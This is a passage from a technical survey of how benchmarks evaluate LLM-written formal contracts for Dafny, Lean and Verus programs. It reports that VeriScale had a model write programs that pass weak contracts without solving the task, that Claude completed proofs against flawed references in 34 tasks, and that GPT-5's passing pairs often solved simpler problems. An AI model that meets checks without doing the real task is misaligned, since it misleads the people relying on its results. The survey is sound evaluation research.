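Bad contracts therefore accounted for more lost points than weak proving in this comparison, but 3.05 points is a low estimate of the loss from failed proofs, because Gemini also failed to prove most of the human-written contracts. Style also affects the result. When the experts rewrote their contracts without recursive functions, the contracts became longer and Gemini proved fewer of them, although the intended behaviour was the same.

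COINS also tests each contract on ten wrong outputs per task, produced by altered copies of the reference program. Every contract that passed on all the correct outputs also passed this test, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that such contracts are usually precise. But the test is lenient, because a contract fails only if Gemini judges that it accepts a wrong output and then proves that it does. A weak contract therefore passes whenever Gemini misjudges it or can't find a proof.

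Another way to settle an undecided check is to run the contract. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. If Verus can prove neither that a contract accepts a test case nor that it rejects it, the tool translates the contract into ordinary Rust code and runs it on that case. A condition on "every i" becomes a loop, so the contract must give i a finite range. Without this fallback, many postcondition checks on the two best models' contracts would have stayed undecided.

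### Larger and harsher test sets

The benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues has 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Its tests consist of valid inputs, invalid inputs, right outputs and wrong outputs, one group for each of the four measures above. Many come from "hacks", inputs that contestants design to break a rival's program after it has passed the official tests. If Codeforces rejects the input as invalid, the precondition should too. Otherwise Codeforces runs the rival's program on the input and judges the output, which adds a test pairing that input with a right or wrong output. On average, a problem has 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 right outputs and 55 wrong outputs.

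A contract must pass every test to count as correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro's contracts did so for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex's for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6's for 51.1%. If the tests had included only valid inputs and correct outputs, the figures would have been 82.4%, 76.6% and 58.7%. Weakness alone accounts for 19 percentage points of GPT-5.3-Codex's failures.

But most failing contracts, for all three models, also failed a test where they should have accepted the output. Some didn't compile, and others were over-restrictive. For one problem, Gemini wrote a complicated postcondition about unions of intervals that rejected valid answers, while Claude wrote a simpler one that passed. The models could often solve the problems for which they wrote wrong contracts. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote wrong contracts for 187 problems with a single right output per input, and it produced a correct Python program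 for 153 of them.

*VERINA* (Ye and colleagues) provided about 13 wrong outputs per problem and fewer than one invalid input on average. *VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) enlarged these tests with outputs from programs written to exploit weak contracts. Several language models wrote contracts for each problem, and a stronger model then wrote programs that satisfy those contracts without solving the problem. For a sorting task, one such program returns a list of zeros of the right length, which meets any contract that checks only order and length. An output becomes a test case if it differs from the reference program's output but one of the generated postconditions accepts it.

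The enlarged set has on average 1,114 wrong outputs, 370 right pairs and 119 invalid inputs per problem. With this set, GPT-5.5's score fell from 68.8% to 44.4% for contracts and from 96.8% to 86.2% for programs. Requiring a contract to pass more tests cannot raise the score, but the size of the drop shows how many faults the smaller set had missed, provided the new cases are labelled correctly.

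The new tests also settled many undecided results. On the original set, Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 64.6% and 77.8%, depending on whether undecided checks counted as failures or passes. On the enlarged set, the range was 45.5% to 50.3%. The upper end fell by 27.5 points and the lower end by 19.1, which suggests that many contracts with undecided checks were wrong. One definite failure is enough to show that a contract is wrong, even if other checks remain undecided.

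### Static test assertions

A tester can also check a contract by writing a caller for it. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, did this for 110 Dafny programs. One of them is a binary search that returns a position of x in a sorted array, or −1 if x is absent:

```
method TestSearch() {
  var a := new int[] [1, 4, 4, 6];
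  var k := BinarySearch(a, 4);
  assert a[1] == a[2] == 4;
  assert k == 1 || k == 2;
}
```

This looks like a unit test, but nobody runs it. Dafny tries to prove the last line from the contract of `BinarySearch` alone. (The line before it is a hint that helps the prover.) With Q for the postcondition, i for the input and A for the assertion, Dafny must show that

for every y, if Q(i, y) then A(y).

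If the postcondition also permits 3, the proof fails. A static test assertion therefore checks every possible wrong output at once, whereas symbolic testing checks only a few corrupted ones. The call itself tests the precondition, because the test would fail if the precondition excluded arrays with repeated elements.

Static assertions can't detect an over-restrictive postcondition, because a stronger postcondition makes them easier to prove. In one program, the description allowed any position of a value in an array, but Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that requires the first position. The code scans from the left and always returns the first, so the method verified and all the ordinary assertions passed.

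To catch such faults, Faria and colleagues added assertions that Dafny should fail to prove. In the array [3, 2, 1, 3], the value 3 occurs at positions 0 and 3, so Dafny shouldn't be able to prove that the result is 0, but with Claude's postcondition it could. Calls with invalid inputs, which Dafny should also reject, test whether a precondition is too loose.

Claude and GPT-5.2 together produced contracts and proofs that passed verification for 108 of the 110 programs. Faria and colleagues compared the contracts for all 110 with expert ones and found 106 equivalent. One had the over-restrictive postcondition, and three had preconditions looser than the description, such as permitting an empty array that the code happens to handle safely. Spec-Harness wouldn't count the empty array as an invalid input, because the code doesn't fail on it. The assertions that should fail exposed all four faults,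 and Claude then corrected them. But an assertion counts as failing whenever Dafny finds no proof, so a fault can still go undetected if the proof is merely difficult.

### Tasks with several right answers

Rules that corrupt a recorded output can produce another right answer when a problem has more than one. In the binary search above, positions 1 and 2 are both right. Suppose the test records 1. Spec-Harness's rules for whole numbers would then produce −1, 0, 2 and 3, and all four would count as wrong. The exact contract accepts 2, as it should, and so scores only 75% on output rejection. A contract that requires the first position rejects all four and scores 100%. It also accepts the recorded output, so it scores perfectly on both output measures, while the correct contract looks weak. A test that recorded 2 would show that the first-position contract is too strict, but a reference program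 that always returns the first position would never produce such a test.

Lahiri rejected a stricter check, in which the verifier must prove that the contract permits only the recorded output, because some correct contracts would fail it. A correct contract for shared elements, for example, permits both [4, 5] and [5, 4]. Lahiri instead used corruptions that insert or drop elements but never reorder them, so on this task they don't produce another correct answer. Faria and colleagues keep the stricter form of proof but let the tester list every correct answer, as in `k == 1 || k == 2`, which works if the tester knows them all.

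The risk of treating a correct output as wrong is greater when a tool searches for outputs that contracts accept. Bai and colleagues keep an output as a wrong example if it differs from the reference output and a generated postcondition accepts it. If the task has several right answers and the generated postcondition is correct, any right answer other than the reference meets both conditions. Unless a further check removes that answer, the benchmark penalises every contract that correctly permits it.

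Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by using each problem's Codeforces checker to decide whether an output is correct. If a hacked program returns an unusual but valid answer, that answer counts as a correct output that the contract must accept. Such tests expose over-restrictive postconditions, but they exist only where a contestant's program happened to produce such an answer.

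## Comparing a contract with a trusted reference contract

Tests on recorded outputs cover only the recorded cases. With a reference contract that people trust to express the task, a prover can compare a candidate contract with it on every input and output. The candidate is weak if it allows some output that the reference rules out, and over-restrictive if it rules out some output that the reference allows. Proving that neither happens shows that the two contracts agree.

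### Four implications

P and Q are the precondition and postcondition of the reference contract, and P′ and Q′ are those of the candidate. VERINA (Ye et al.) tests the precondition and postcondition separately, with two implications for each.

| Implication, for every input x and output y | What a failure shows about the candidate |
|---|---|
| P(x) implies P′(x) | It excludes an input that the reference permits |
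| P′(x) implies P(x) | It permits an input that the reference excludes |
| P(x) and Q′(x, y) imply Q(x, y) | Its postcondition is weak |
| P(x) and Q(x, y) imply Q′(x, y) | Its postcondition is over-restrictive |

Suppose the reference is the exact contract for the maximum of two numbers. The candidate "m is at least as large as every element" fails the third implication, because it accepts 1 for the list (0, 0). The candidate "m equals an element that is strictly larger than the other" fails the fourth, because it rejects 1 for the list (1, 1).

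The last two implications use the reference's precondition and ignore the candidate's, so one mistake can count twice. Suppose the second candidate also had a precondition requiring a and b to differ. It would be exact on every input it permits, but it would still fail the fourth implication on (1, 1), because the reference permits that list. It would lose credit for both its precondition and its postcondition, although only the precondition needs repair.

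VERINA's evaluator first uses a language model to try to prove each implication in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. If the model fails, the evaluator checks the implication on recorded test cases. When a recorded output is wrong, the third implication holds only if the candidate rejects that output, so this fallback is equivalent to the tests in the previous section. The evaluator also runs the same procedure on the negation of each implication and uses whichever result is definite.

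OpenAI's o3, the best of ten general-purpose models, wrote contracts that passed all four checks for 52.3% of the tasks. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) note in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* that the prover rarely proves or disproves an implication. The 52.3% therefore depends mostly on tests, and it would probably fall on a larger test set, as GPT-5.5's score did with VeriScale.

### Full equivalence in CLEVER

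Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, accept only a proof. Their benchmark has 161 HumanEval tasks, each with a reference contract that a person wrote in Lean. A language model reads the English description and writes a contract without seeing the reference. It must then prove the two equivalent, write a program, and prove that the program meets the reference. With R for the reference and C for the candidate, the equivalence theorem is

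for every program f, (R(f, x) for every x) if and only if (C(f, x) for every x).

R(f, x) means that f satisfies the reference on input x. Any precondition goes inside R or C as the left side of an implication, so CLEVER doesn't score it separately.

One task is to add two integers, x and y. The reference contract requires that the result minus x minus y equal zero. This indirect wording keeps a model from copying the program out of the contract. One model generated a contract requiring that the result equal x + y. The proof that the two contracts are equivalent derives each equation from the other by rearranging terms.

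Thakur and colleagues tested six systems, each combining a model with a proof method, and allowed ten minutes per task. Between 71% and 87% of the contracts compiled, but each system proved only one to three of them equivalent to the reference. The addition task was the only one that any system completed from start to finish. Five systems completed it (0.621% of the benchmark), and the sixth completed none.

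Such scores can't rank six systems. Yang and colleagues, who designed COINS partly in response, call CLEVER's signal sparse and hard to interpret, because a failure may come from the contract, the program or the prover. They also warn that the reference contracts may be biased or inconsistent.

Proof difficulty has since become less of a problem. Sosso and colleagues ran CLEVER with coding agents that could call Lean and search its library, usually for up to an hour per attempt. In the first run, Claude Opus 4.6 proved equivalence for 59 tasks, GPT-5.4 for 49 and Kimi K2.5 for 34. Only four of Claude's 102 failures were timeouts. The best end-to-end result was also 59 tasks, up from one in 2025, though the models, tools and time limits had all changed.

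The theorem also holds whenever no program can meet either contract, even if the contracts differ, because both sides of the "if and only if" are then false for every f. For example, "m equals a strictly larger element" and "m equals a strictly smaller element" both forbid every output on a tie. No program meets either, so they are equivalent under CLEVER's theorem, yet they differ on every list with unequal elements. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the contracts separately on each input, which would expose the difference.

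### Scoring one clause at a time

A full equivalence proof gives no credit for a contract that is nearly right. *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores individual clauses instead. Its tool, also called SpecSyn, uses a language model to write contracts for C functions and loop invariants, which are conditions that hold on every pass through a loop. The benchmark has 50 C files, averaging 456 lines, with reference contracts and invariants.

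Precision is the share of generated clauses that are correct. To check a clause, the tester adds it to code that already contains the reference clauses and counts it as correct if Frama-C can prove it there. The reference clauses are needed because the proof of one clause often depends on others, so a correct clause could fail without them. Recall is the share of reference clauses that the generated clauses cover.

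| Tool, using GPT-5 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SpecSyn | 97% | 76% |
| Codex | 88% | 68% |
| SpecGen | 83% | 60% |
| Preguss | 94% | 31% |
| AutoSpec | 67% | 16% |

Judged by precision alone, Preguss looks almost as good as SpecSyn, because a trivially true clause counts as correct. Preguss focuses on preventing runtime errors, so its clauses specify little about what a function computes. SpecSyn looks for gaps in a contract by generating mutants of the code. If the contract kills fewer than three quarters of them, SpecSyn gives the model a surviving mutant, and the model proposes clauses that would exclude it. Without this step, SpecSyn's recall falls to 63%.

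The recall figures are harder to interpret than the precision figures. For a reference clause r and generated clauses g₁ to gₙ at the same point in the code, Ma and colleagues count r as covered if the verifier proves

r if and only if (g₁ and … and gₙ).

Coverage should require only that the generated clauses together imply the reference clause r. If r must also imply the generated clauses, then as pure logic an exact copy of a two-clause contract would be penalised, because neither clause alone implies both. If the verifier may also use the fact that the code satisfies r, even the clause `true` counts as equivalent to r. The definition doesn't specify which facts the verifier may use, so the coverage figures are safer for comparing tools than for estimating how much behaviour a contract captures.

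Three doctoral students drafted most of the reference contracts from the code and revised them until all three agreed. Because the drafts were based on the code, these contracts may reproduce its bugs.

### Contracts that cannot be ranked

*Path2Spec* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses implication to rank contracts by strength. A candidate is at least as strong as the reference if it permits every input the reference permits and allows no additional outputs. The paper calls the candidate incomplete if it is worse on one of these criteria and no better on the other. If it is better on one and worse on the other, the result is "undetermined".

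They applied this rule to SpecGen, using GPT-3.5-turbo, on 125 Java programs with 173 human-written pairs of precondition and postcondition. SpecGen produced 107 pairs that passed verification. Of these, 37 (34.6%) were incomplete, 29 (27.1%) were undetermined, and the other 41 were at least as strong as the reference. A newer model also produced weak contracts. When Huang and colleagues reran SpecGen on two other benchmarks, 25% to 33% of its verified contracts were vacuous with GPT-3.5-turbo, and 13% to 19% with DeepSeek-R1.

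Two contracts for the maximum show why some pairs have no ranking. Contract A has the wider precondition and the looser postcondition.

| | Contract A | Contract B |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | None | a and b differ |
| Postcondition | m is at least as large as every element | m is the maximum |
| Is output 2 allowed for (0, 1)? | Yes | No |
| Is output 0 allowed for (1, 1)? | No | Yes |

A program that returns the maximum plus one meets A but not B. A program that returns the maximum when there is no tie and 0 when there is meets B but not A. Neither contract implies the other, so neither is stronger. A caller whose lists may contain ties can use only A, while a caller who needs the actual maximum can use only B. Comparing each contract with the exact one would show that both are weaker than it.

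Some of the 29 "undetermined" pairs might be ranked if the rule compared preconditions and postconditions differently. Suppose B is the reference, and the candidate has no precondition and the postcondition "if a and b differ, m is the maximum". The candidate's precondition is wider and, if the solver considers all inputs, its postcondition is looser, so the rule can't rank it. But the two contracts allow exactly the same input-output pairs. Comparing the postconditions only on inputs that the reference permits, as VERINA does, would show that the candidate is at least as strong.

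Huang and colleagues' own tool, Path2Spec, uses a language model to write a precondition and postcondition for each path through the program. On a set of 120 Java programs, it produced verified contracts for 87.5%, compared with 66.7% for SpecGen. Verification doesn't measure strength, so better evidence of improvement comes from their human ratings, which rose from an average of 2.4 to 3.4 out of 4.

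### Errors in the reference contracts

All these comparisons depend on the reference being right. For CLEVER, people spent an average of 25 minutes writing each reference contract and 15 minutes reviewing it. Sosso and colleagues nevertheless found 80 of the 161 contracts arguably wrong. They sent every finding to the CLEVER team, which accepted them all.

One of the faulty references appears in the CLEVER paper as an illustration of good design. The program should return true exactly when a list is a palindrome and its sum is at most w. The reference has four clauses:

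- If the result is true, the list is a palindrome.
- If the result is true, the sum is at most w.
- If the list is not a palindrome, the result is false.
- If the sum is greater than w, the result is false.

The last two clauses only restate the first two. No clause requires the result to be true, so a program that always returns false satisfies the contract. A correct candidate implies this reference, but the reference doesn't imply the candidate, so the comparison makes the candidate look over-restrictive. If a reference is too strict, a correct candidate looks too weak.

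In 48 of the 80 references, the fault came from a pitfall of writing in Lean. Fifteen contained errors such as joining a condition on the input to the rest of the contract with "and" instead of "implies". One of these requires a modulus p to be positive and the result to be correct, so no program can satisfy it when p is 0. Another 12 lacked parentheses, which changed how Lean grouped the clauses. A further 21 references misstated the task. One describes decryption instead of encryption, and another selects the smallest prime instead of the largest.

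Proving programs correct exposed fewer of these errors. In total, 81 tasks were flawed, including one with a faulty helper function. While trying to prove a program correct, Claude reported that the reference was faulty in 44 of them, but in 34 others it completed the proof against the flawed contract. An earlier study that tested CLEVER's contracts automatically had flagged only 18 tasks. Comparing a reference with an independently written contract is therefore a good way to find errors in the reference, even when it is a poor measure of the candidate.

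VERINA's references have had less scrutiny. In a preliminary experiment, Sosso and colleagues asked provers to verify reference programs against reference contracts, which exposed errors in six of VERINA's 189 tasks and 17 of 49 CLEVER tasks. Some of the errors were in the programs rather than the contracts. The provers didn't receive the English descriptions, so they could detect a mismatch between a program and its contract, but not a misinterpretation of the task that both shared. VERINA therefore probably has more than six tasks with errors.

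### When the reference is one acceptable reading

Even a sound reference contract may reflect only one reading of the description. After Claude's first run, Sosso and colleagues sorted the 102 failures by the cause Claude gave for each.

| Reason for the failure | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Error in the reference | 66 |
| Two different but defensible readings | 22 |
| Error in Claude's contract | 9 |
| Errors in both | 1 |
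| Timeout | 4 |

By this count, only ten failures involved an error in the contract under test. Claude was judging its own work, but Sosso and colleagues inspected its arguments and found them reliable. GPT-5.4 and Kimi separately found the reference at fault in 77 of the 81 tasks that the audit finally classed as flawed.

In the final classification, 13 tasks had a sound reference that no candidate from Claude matched, because the reference and the candidates were based on different readings of the task. For two tasks that return a list, the reference allows the elements in any order, while Claude's contract requires the order of the input. The failed implication shows this difference but not whether the order matters.

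Whether a contract is stronger or weaker than the reference also doesn't settle which of the two is better. When Claude's reading differed from the reference in its first run, its contract was stronger in 15 cases, weaker in one, and could not be ranked in six. For GPT-5.4, four were stronger and 12 weaker. Both models were compared with the same references, so the difference reflects how each model tends to write contracts.

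The line between an error and an unusual reading is also unclear. In a task about swapping upper and lower case, the reference requires each output letter to have the opposite case but doesn't require it to be the same letter, so it accepts "XXXXX" for "hello". Sosso and colleagues include this reference among the 80 errors, but elsewhere in the paper they call it an uncommon but defensible reading. GPT-5.4 reported errors in five of the 13 references that the audit treats as sound.

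Sometimes no program can satisfy the most literal reading of a task's description. One task asks for a root of a polynomial of odd degree, and Claude's contracts required an exact root. But CLEVER requires the program to return a fraction, and x³ + 2 has no root that is a fraction. The reference contract avoids this problem by accepting any result at which the polynomial is within a millionth of zero. The description doesn't mention a tolerance, so a model had no basis for including one.

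Sosso and colleagues tried to handle the ambiguity by asking Claude for every acceptable reading of 105 tasks. Claude wrote 290 contracts, and the 15 that matched the reference covered 11 tasks. They recommend settling on one reading before scoring, either by making the description more precise or by having a language model find and resolve ambiguities.

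## Proving that a contract allows one output or several

Half of CLEVER's reference contracts are arguably wrong, which is a good reason to look for tests that need no reference. One such test ignores the English description and checks whether the contract permits more than one output for the same input. If a task has one right answer for each input, a contract that permits two answers for some input is weak. A verifier can prove that a contract permits only one output, and a second program that satisfies the contract but returns a different output can show that it permits several.

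### The equivalence score

Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025), in *VeriEquivBench*, score a Dafny program and its contract together. The pair earns an "equivalence score" if Dafny proves that the program meets the contract and that the contract permits no output other than the program's. The first proof is ordinary verification. For the second, a script writes a new method that calls the original one. Here is such a method for the contract "m is at least as large as every element":

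```
method CheckMax(s: seq<int>)
  requires |s| == 2
{
  var m: int := *;
  assume {:axiom} m >= s[0] && m >= s[1];
  var value := Max(s);
  assert value == m;
}
```

The first two lines of the body make `m` an arbitrary output that the postcondition permits. If Dafny proves the last line, every permitted value equals the result of `Max`. The proof fails here because the contract permits both 1 and 2 for the list (0, 1). It succeeds with the exact contract, because `value` and `m` are then both elements of the list and at least as large as every element. Each is therefore at least as large as the other, and they must be equal.

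This check compares two arbitrary outputs that the contract permits, because Dafny ignores the body of `Max`. Zeng and colleagues describe it as proving that the contract implies the code, but the code matters only because verifying it shows that at least one permitted output exists.

The check needs neither a reference contract nor tests, so Zeng and colleagues could run it on three earlier Dafny benchmarks. The programs that passed made up 76% of Dafny-Synthesis, 61% of CloverBench and 43% of DafnyBench, whose creators didn't set out to collect complete contracts. These figures are hard to read as measures of quality, because a program can fail either because its contract permits several outputs or because Dafny missed a proof.

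One method that failed the check reverses an array in place. Its postcondition gives the new value of every element. Zeng and colleagues repaired it by adding that the array's length stays the same, and the check then passed. But arrays in Dafny have a fixed length, so the new clause excludes nothing. It probably helped only because the check used an arbitrary array without guaranteeing that its length stayed the same.

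In another case they found a gap but missed the most serious one. The task was to list the elements that occur in exactly one of two arrays. They attributed the failure to the order of the result, which the contract leaves open. The contract also accepts an empty list, because it restricts the elements in the result but doesn't require the result to contain any.

### Models that write both the program and the contract

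VeriEquivBench has 2,389 problems, most of them from the programming-practice site LeetCode. To test models on problems they couldn't have seen in training, Zeng and colleagues used TagComp, a set that a language model wrote from random combinations of topics. Each model had four attempts to turn an English description into a Dafny program with a contract. If an attempt earned the equivalence score, Grok-4 translated its contract back into English, and Claude 4 judged whether the translation matched the original description.

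The three main models were GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025. Claude solved 75.8% of the simple problems in CloverBench but none in TagComp. Most of its TagComp programs (73.8%) had no syntax errors, so the difficulty was in the proofs and contracts. GPT-5 had the highest equivalence score on TagComp, at 2.65%, and many of its successful pairs solved a simpler problem than the one described.

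That is possible because the score does not measure whether the program or its contract fits the task. A program that always returns 0, with the postcondition "the result is 0", gets that score. In a subtler example from the paper, the program should count the ways to arrange n chess players in a tournament bracket. Claude's program returned 2ⁿ⁻¹, the number of ways the n − 1 games could turn out in a fixed bracket. Its contract required exactly that number, so the pair passed the equivalence check. The program also passed at least 85% of the unit tests that a model had written for the problem.

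The translation step is meant to catch such cases. On a filtered set of contracts from the LeetCode problems, the judge accepted 83% of Grok-4's translations. For the tournament problem, the judge correctly gave a score of 5 out of 100, but the accompanying explanation discusses revenues at a ski resort. The explanation for a task about routes through a museum compares it with a problem about mountain elevations. Either the judge or the paper mixed up several problems, so these two examples are poor evidence that the judge can tell a right contract from a wrong one.

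### Counting the permitted outputs

The equivalence check can prove that a contract permits one output, but it can't prove that a contract permits several. DafnyCert, the tool by Silva and colleagues, does both. It rests on the set of outputs that a contract permits for an input x:

A(x) = {y : Q(x, y)}

A contract is "strong", or single-output, if A(x) has exactly one element for every input x that satisfies the precondition. It is "weak" if A(x) has more than one element for some such input, and "infeasible" if A(x) is empty for some such input. A "vacuous" contract permits no inputs. "Multi-output" is a more accurate name than DafnyCert's "weak", because all the permitted outputs may be right. The contracts for the maximum of two numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, show how the labels relate to the task.

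| Contract | Fewest outputs permitted for an input | Most outputs permitted for an input | DafnyCert's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `true` | 3 | 3 | Weak |
| Unsatisfiable precondition | No permitted input | No permitted input | Vacuous |
| m at least as large as every element | 1 | 3 | Weak |
| Exact postcondition, precondition a ≠ b | 1 | 1 | Strong |
| m equal to a strictly larger element | 0 | 1 | Infeasible |
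| m equal to the smaller element | 1 | 1 | Strong |
| Exact contract | 1 | 1 | Strong |

Three contracts get the label "strong", although one of them excludes ties and another describes the minimum.

### Certifying a single output

To prove that a contract is single-output, DafnyCert generates a method that calls the original one twice on equal inputs and promises equal results:

```
method MaxTwice(s1: seq<int>, s2: seq<int>)
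    returns (m1: int, m2: int)
  requires |s1| == 2 && |s2| == 2
  requires s1 == s2
  ensures m1 == m2
{
  m1 := Max(s1);
  m2 := Max(s2);
}
```

If we ran this method, the two calls would return the same number whatever the contract said, because `Max` is deterministic. Dafny sees only the contract, so it must prove that

for every x, y₁ and y₂, if P(x) and Q(x, y₁) and Q(x, y₂), then y₁ = y₂.

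If the proof succeeds, the contract permits at most one output for each input. It also permits at least one, because the original program verifies. Finally, the "prove `false`" probe checks for a precondition that no input satisfies, though it can miss one.

Dafny sometimes needs extra steps to complete the proof. For example, one method takes a list of numbers and returns the sums of neighbours, so [1, 2, 5] becomes [3, 7]. Its contract fixes the length of the result and the value of each element, so only one output is allowed for each input. Dafny still fails to conclude that two lists satisfying the contract for the same input are equal until the certificate adds steps that compare them element by element. A certificate may contain any number of these steps but no `assume`, so Dafny has to prove each one.

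This condition is logically equivalent to the one Zeng and colleagues check with one call and an arbitrary value, but the second call makes it easier to prove. For a method that squares every element of an array, the one-call check fails even though the contract is single-output. Dafny can't establish that the arbitrary array existed before the call, so it loses the facts it had about the array's contents. It keeps those facts when the array comes from a real call. DafnyCert proved 515 contracts single-output without help, compared with 453 for the one-call check on the same methods.

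### Certifying several outputs

A certificate that a contract allows several outputs consists of a second program that also meets the contract and an input x on which the two programs return different results. Both programs verify, so both results satisfy the postcondition and A(x) has at least two elements.

One VeriEquivBench task gives the heights of a ladder's rungs and the greatest distance, `dist`, that a climber can cover in one step. The program must find the smallest number of rungs to add so that the climber can reach the top from the floor. The benchmark labels the contract strong, but its only postcondition is `result >= 0`.

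DafnyCert replaced the body of the method with `result := 0`, and Dafny verified the new version. It then ran both programs on a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a `dist` of 1. The original correctly returned 462, because the climber needs a rung at every height from 1 to 462. The new version returned 0, so the contract allows more than one output for this input. Anyone can check this result by verifying and running both programs again.

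Running the programs also shows which surviving mutants are not equivalent to the original. Amaral and colleagues had to work this out by hand with MutDafny. Their tool generated 118,458 mutants from 794 programs, and 30,459 survived. Of these, 11,035 were in methods with a postcondition. That was far too many to read, so they checked a sample of 284, which took one person eight hours.

The work exposed five weak contracts. One, for a method that inserts a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid tree but not to contain the new value, so a program that returned the old tree unchanged would pass verification.

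DafnyCert uses MutDafny to produce its second programs, then tests them to find those that aren't equivalent to the original. It generates up to 200 inputs that satisfy the precondition and runs the original and each surviving mutant on them. A different result on any input proves that the mutant isn't equivalent, but identical results don't prove that it is, because an untested input could still give a different result.

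Finding permitted inputs can be hard. The ladder method accepts only lists of positive heights in strictly increasing order, and a random list almost never meets that condition. DafnyCert therefore recognises common forms of precondition and builds inputs that satisfy them. It found at least one permitted input for 96.4% of the methods in the study, compared with 87.8% when it drew values at random and discarded the unsuitable ones.

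Silva and colleagues also added nine kinds of alteration to MutDafny's 40. The simplest replaces the whole body with default values, as in the ladder example. In a random sample of 491 VeriEquivBench methods, 431 had contracts that allow several outputs. This alteration alone was enough to identify 69% of those contracts, because they accept a program that ignores its input.

Verifying mutants takes most of the computing time, so the final version of DafnyCert uses only 12 kinds of alteration. On the sample, these 12 produced less than a quarter as many mutants as the full set. They also found more of the multi-output contracts (402 instead of 381), because runs with the full set timed out on 96 methods.

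### Certificates for 3,910 methods

Silva and colleagues applied DafnyCert to 218 methods from Dafny-Synthesis and 3,692 from VeriEquivBench. The tool produced certificates for 3,570 of the 3,910 methods, or 91.3%, in 58 hours of computing.

| | Single-output | Multi-output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified automatically | 515 | 3,055 | 3,570 |
| Certified later | 72 | 268 | 340 |
| Total | 587 | 3,323 | 3,910 |

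The two kinds of failure had different causes. The 72 single-output contracts needed longer proofs, and 59 of them required a separate lemma proved by induction. More time wouldn't have helped, because Dafny typically gave up after a few seconds. Among the 268 multi-output contracts, DafnyCert found no permitted input for 107. For another 145, it had inputs, but no mutant behaved differently on any of them.

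The researchers completed four of the missing certificates by hand and gave the other 336 to a Claude Code agent running Claude Sonnet 5, which completed them all for about $90. A separate validator checks every certificate, so nobody has to trust the agent. The validator confirms that the original method and its contract are unchanged and that the added text contains no unproved assumption, then runs Dafny. An agent that misunderstood a contract would fail to produce a certificate. A false certificate could be accepted only through an error in Dafny or the validator, or a vacuous precondition that the probe misses.

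The dataset is less varied than its size suggests. Both sources consist of short, self-contained exercises. Silva and colleagues also excluded 2,880 methods, 2,612 of them because Dafny didn't verify them.

### Errors in the benchmarks' labels

Both benchmarks label each contract as strong or weak. People assigned the labels in Dafny-Synthesis, while those in VeriEquivBench depend on how a language model produced the contract. The certificates contradict 638 of the 3,910 labels (16.3%).

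Some of the disagreement in VeriEquivBench is an artefact of labelling whole files, which may contain several methods. A helper method with a single-output contract can be labelled "weak" because of the rest of its file. Silva and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 1,534 files with only one method.

| Source and original label | Methods | Certificate disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| VeriEquivBench, labelled strong | 359 | 252 (70.2%) |
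| VeriEquivBench, labelled weak | 1,175 | 88 (7.5%) |
| Dafny-Synthesis, labelled strong | 185 | 19 (10.3%) |
| Dafny-Synthesis, labelled weak | 33 | 1 (3.0%) |

The ladder contract is one of the 252. Such a label could arise because Zeng and colleagues labelled each contract by the step that produced it. A language model first translated each description directly into a contract, which they labelled "strong" whether or not any program could be verified against it. The model then used that contract, the description and a working Python solution to write a Dafny program that verified. They labelled this program's contract "weak".

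The opposite error occurred in 88 contracts, which were labelled weak but certified as allowing only one output. Silva and colleagues read ten of them, and each matched its task's description. In five of the ten tasks, the contract labelled strong had no postcondition, so it was the weaker of the pair.

The 70.2% is probably higher than the error rate among all of VeriEquivBench's strong labels. The study could include only methods that Dafny verifies, and methods with demanding contracts often fail verification, whereas a method with no postcondition leaves little to prove. Zeng and colleagues reported that only about 7% of their strong contracts passed the equivalence check.

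The human labels were much better. In 19 of the 20 disagreements in Dafny-Synthesis, people had labelled a contract strong although it permits several outputs. In the remaining case, the contract permits only one output, but not the one the description asks for. The person who labelled it weak had judged it against the task, and Silva and colleagues agree that the label is right in that sense.

A certificate that a contract allows several outputs proves its label wrong only if the task has a single right answer. Silva and colleagues state this condition but don't report how many of the 252 contracts, or of the 19, belong to such tasks. In Dafny-Synthesis, the original MutDafny found no second program for eight of 50 multi-output contracts, but new alterations that only change the order of elements in a list produced one for nearly all of the eight. Someone who considered the order irrelevant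 could reasonably have labelled such a contract strong.

### Lines of code that a proof uses

Silva and colleagues had certificates for every method, so they could measure how often two other tools gave the right verdict. The first was the equivalence check from VeriEquivBench, which they call VEB-Check. Silva, Martins and Mendes (2026) designed the second, described in *ProofPulse*, to show programmers which parts of a program a proof relies on.

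When Dafny's prover succeeds, it can list the facts it used, and ProofPulse traces these facts back to lines of code. ProofPulse counts a contract as strong if the proof of the postcondition uses every line of the method's body. Otherwise it counts the contract as weak, because the contract may not constrain what the unused lines do.

The second half of this rule is unreliable. For example, if `Max` has the postcondition "m is at least as large as every element", the proof uses the comparison and both assignments, so ProofPulse would classify the contract as strong. But 23 wrong programs also satisfy that postcondition. Silva, Martins and Mendes acknowledge the problem and illustrate it with a method that computes the volume of a cylinder.

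| Tool | Proved single-output (of 587) | Proved multi-output (of 3,323) | Correlation with the certificates, all methods | Correlation where all three tools give a verdict | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VEB-Check | 453 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 2.1 hours |
| ProofPulse | 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 4.2 hours |
| DafnyCert | 515 | 3,055 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 58.0 hours |

The correlation is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the tool does no better than guessing and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The share of right verdicts would be misleading, because 85% of the contracts are multi-output and a tool that always answered "weak" would be right about all of those. The first correlation counts a missing verdict as an error. DafnyCert has an advantage because the reference verdicts include its own certificates, which are right by definition. Its correlation is below 1 only because it couldn't certify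 340 methods.

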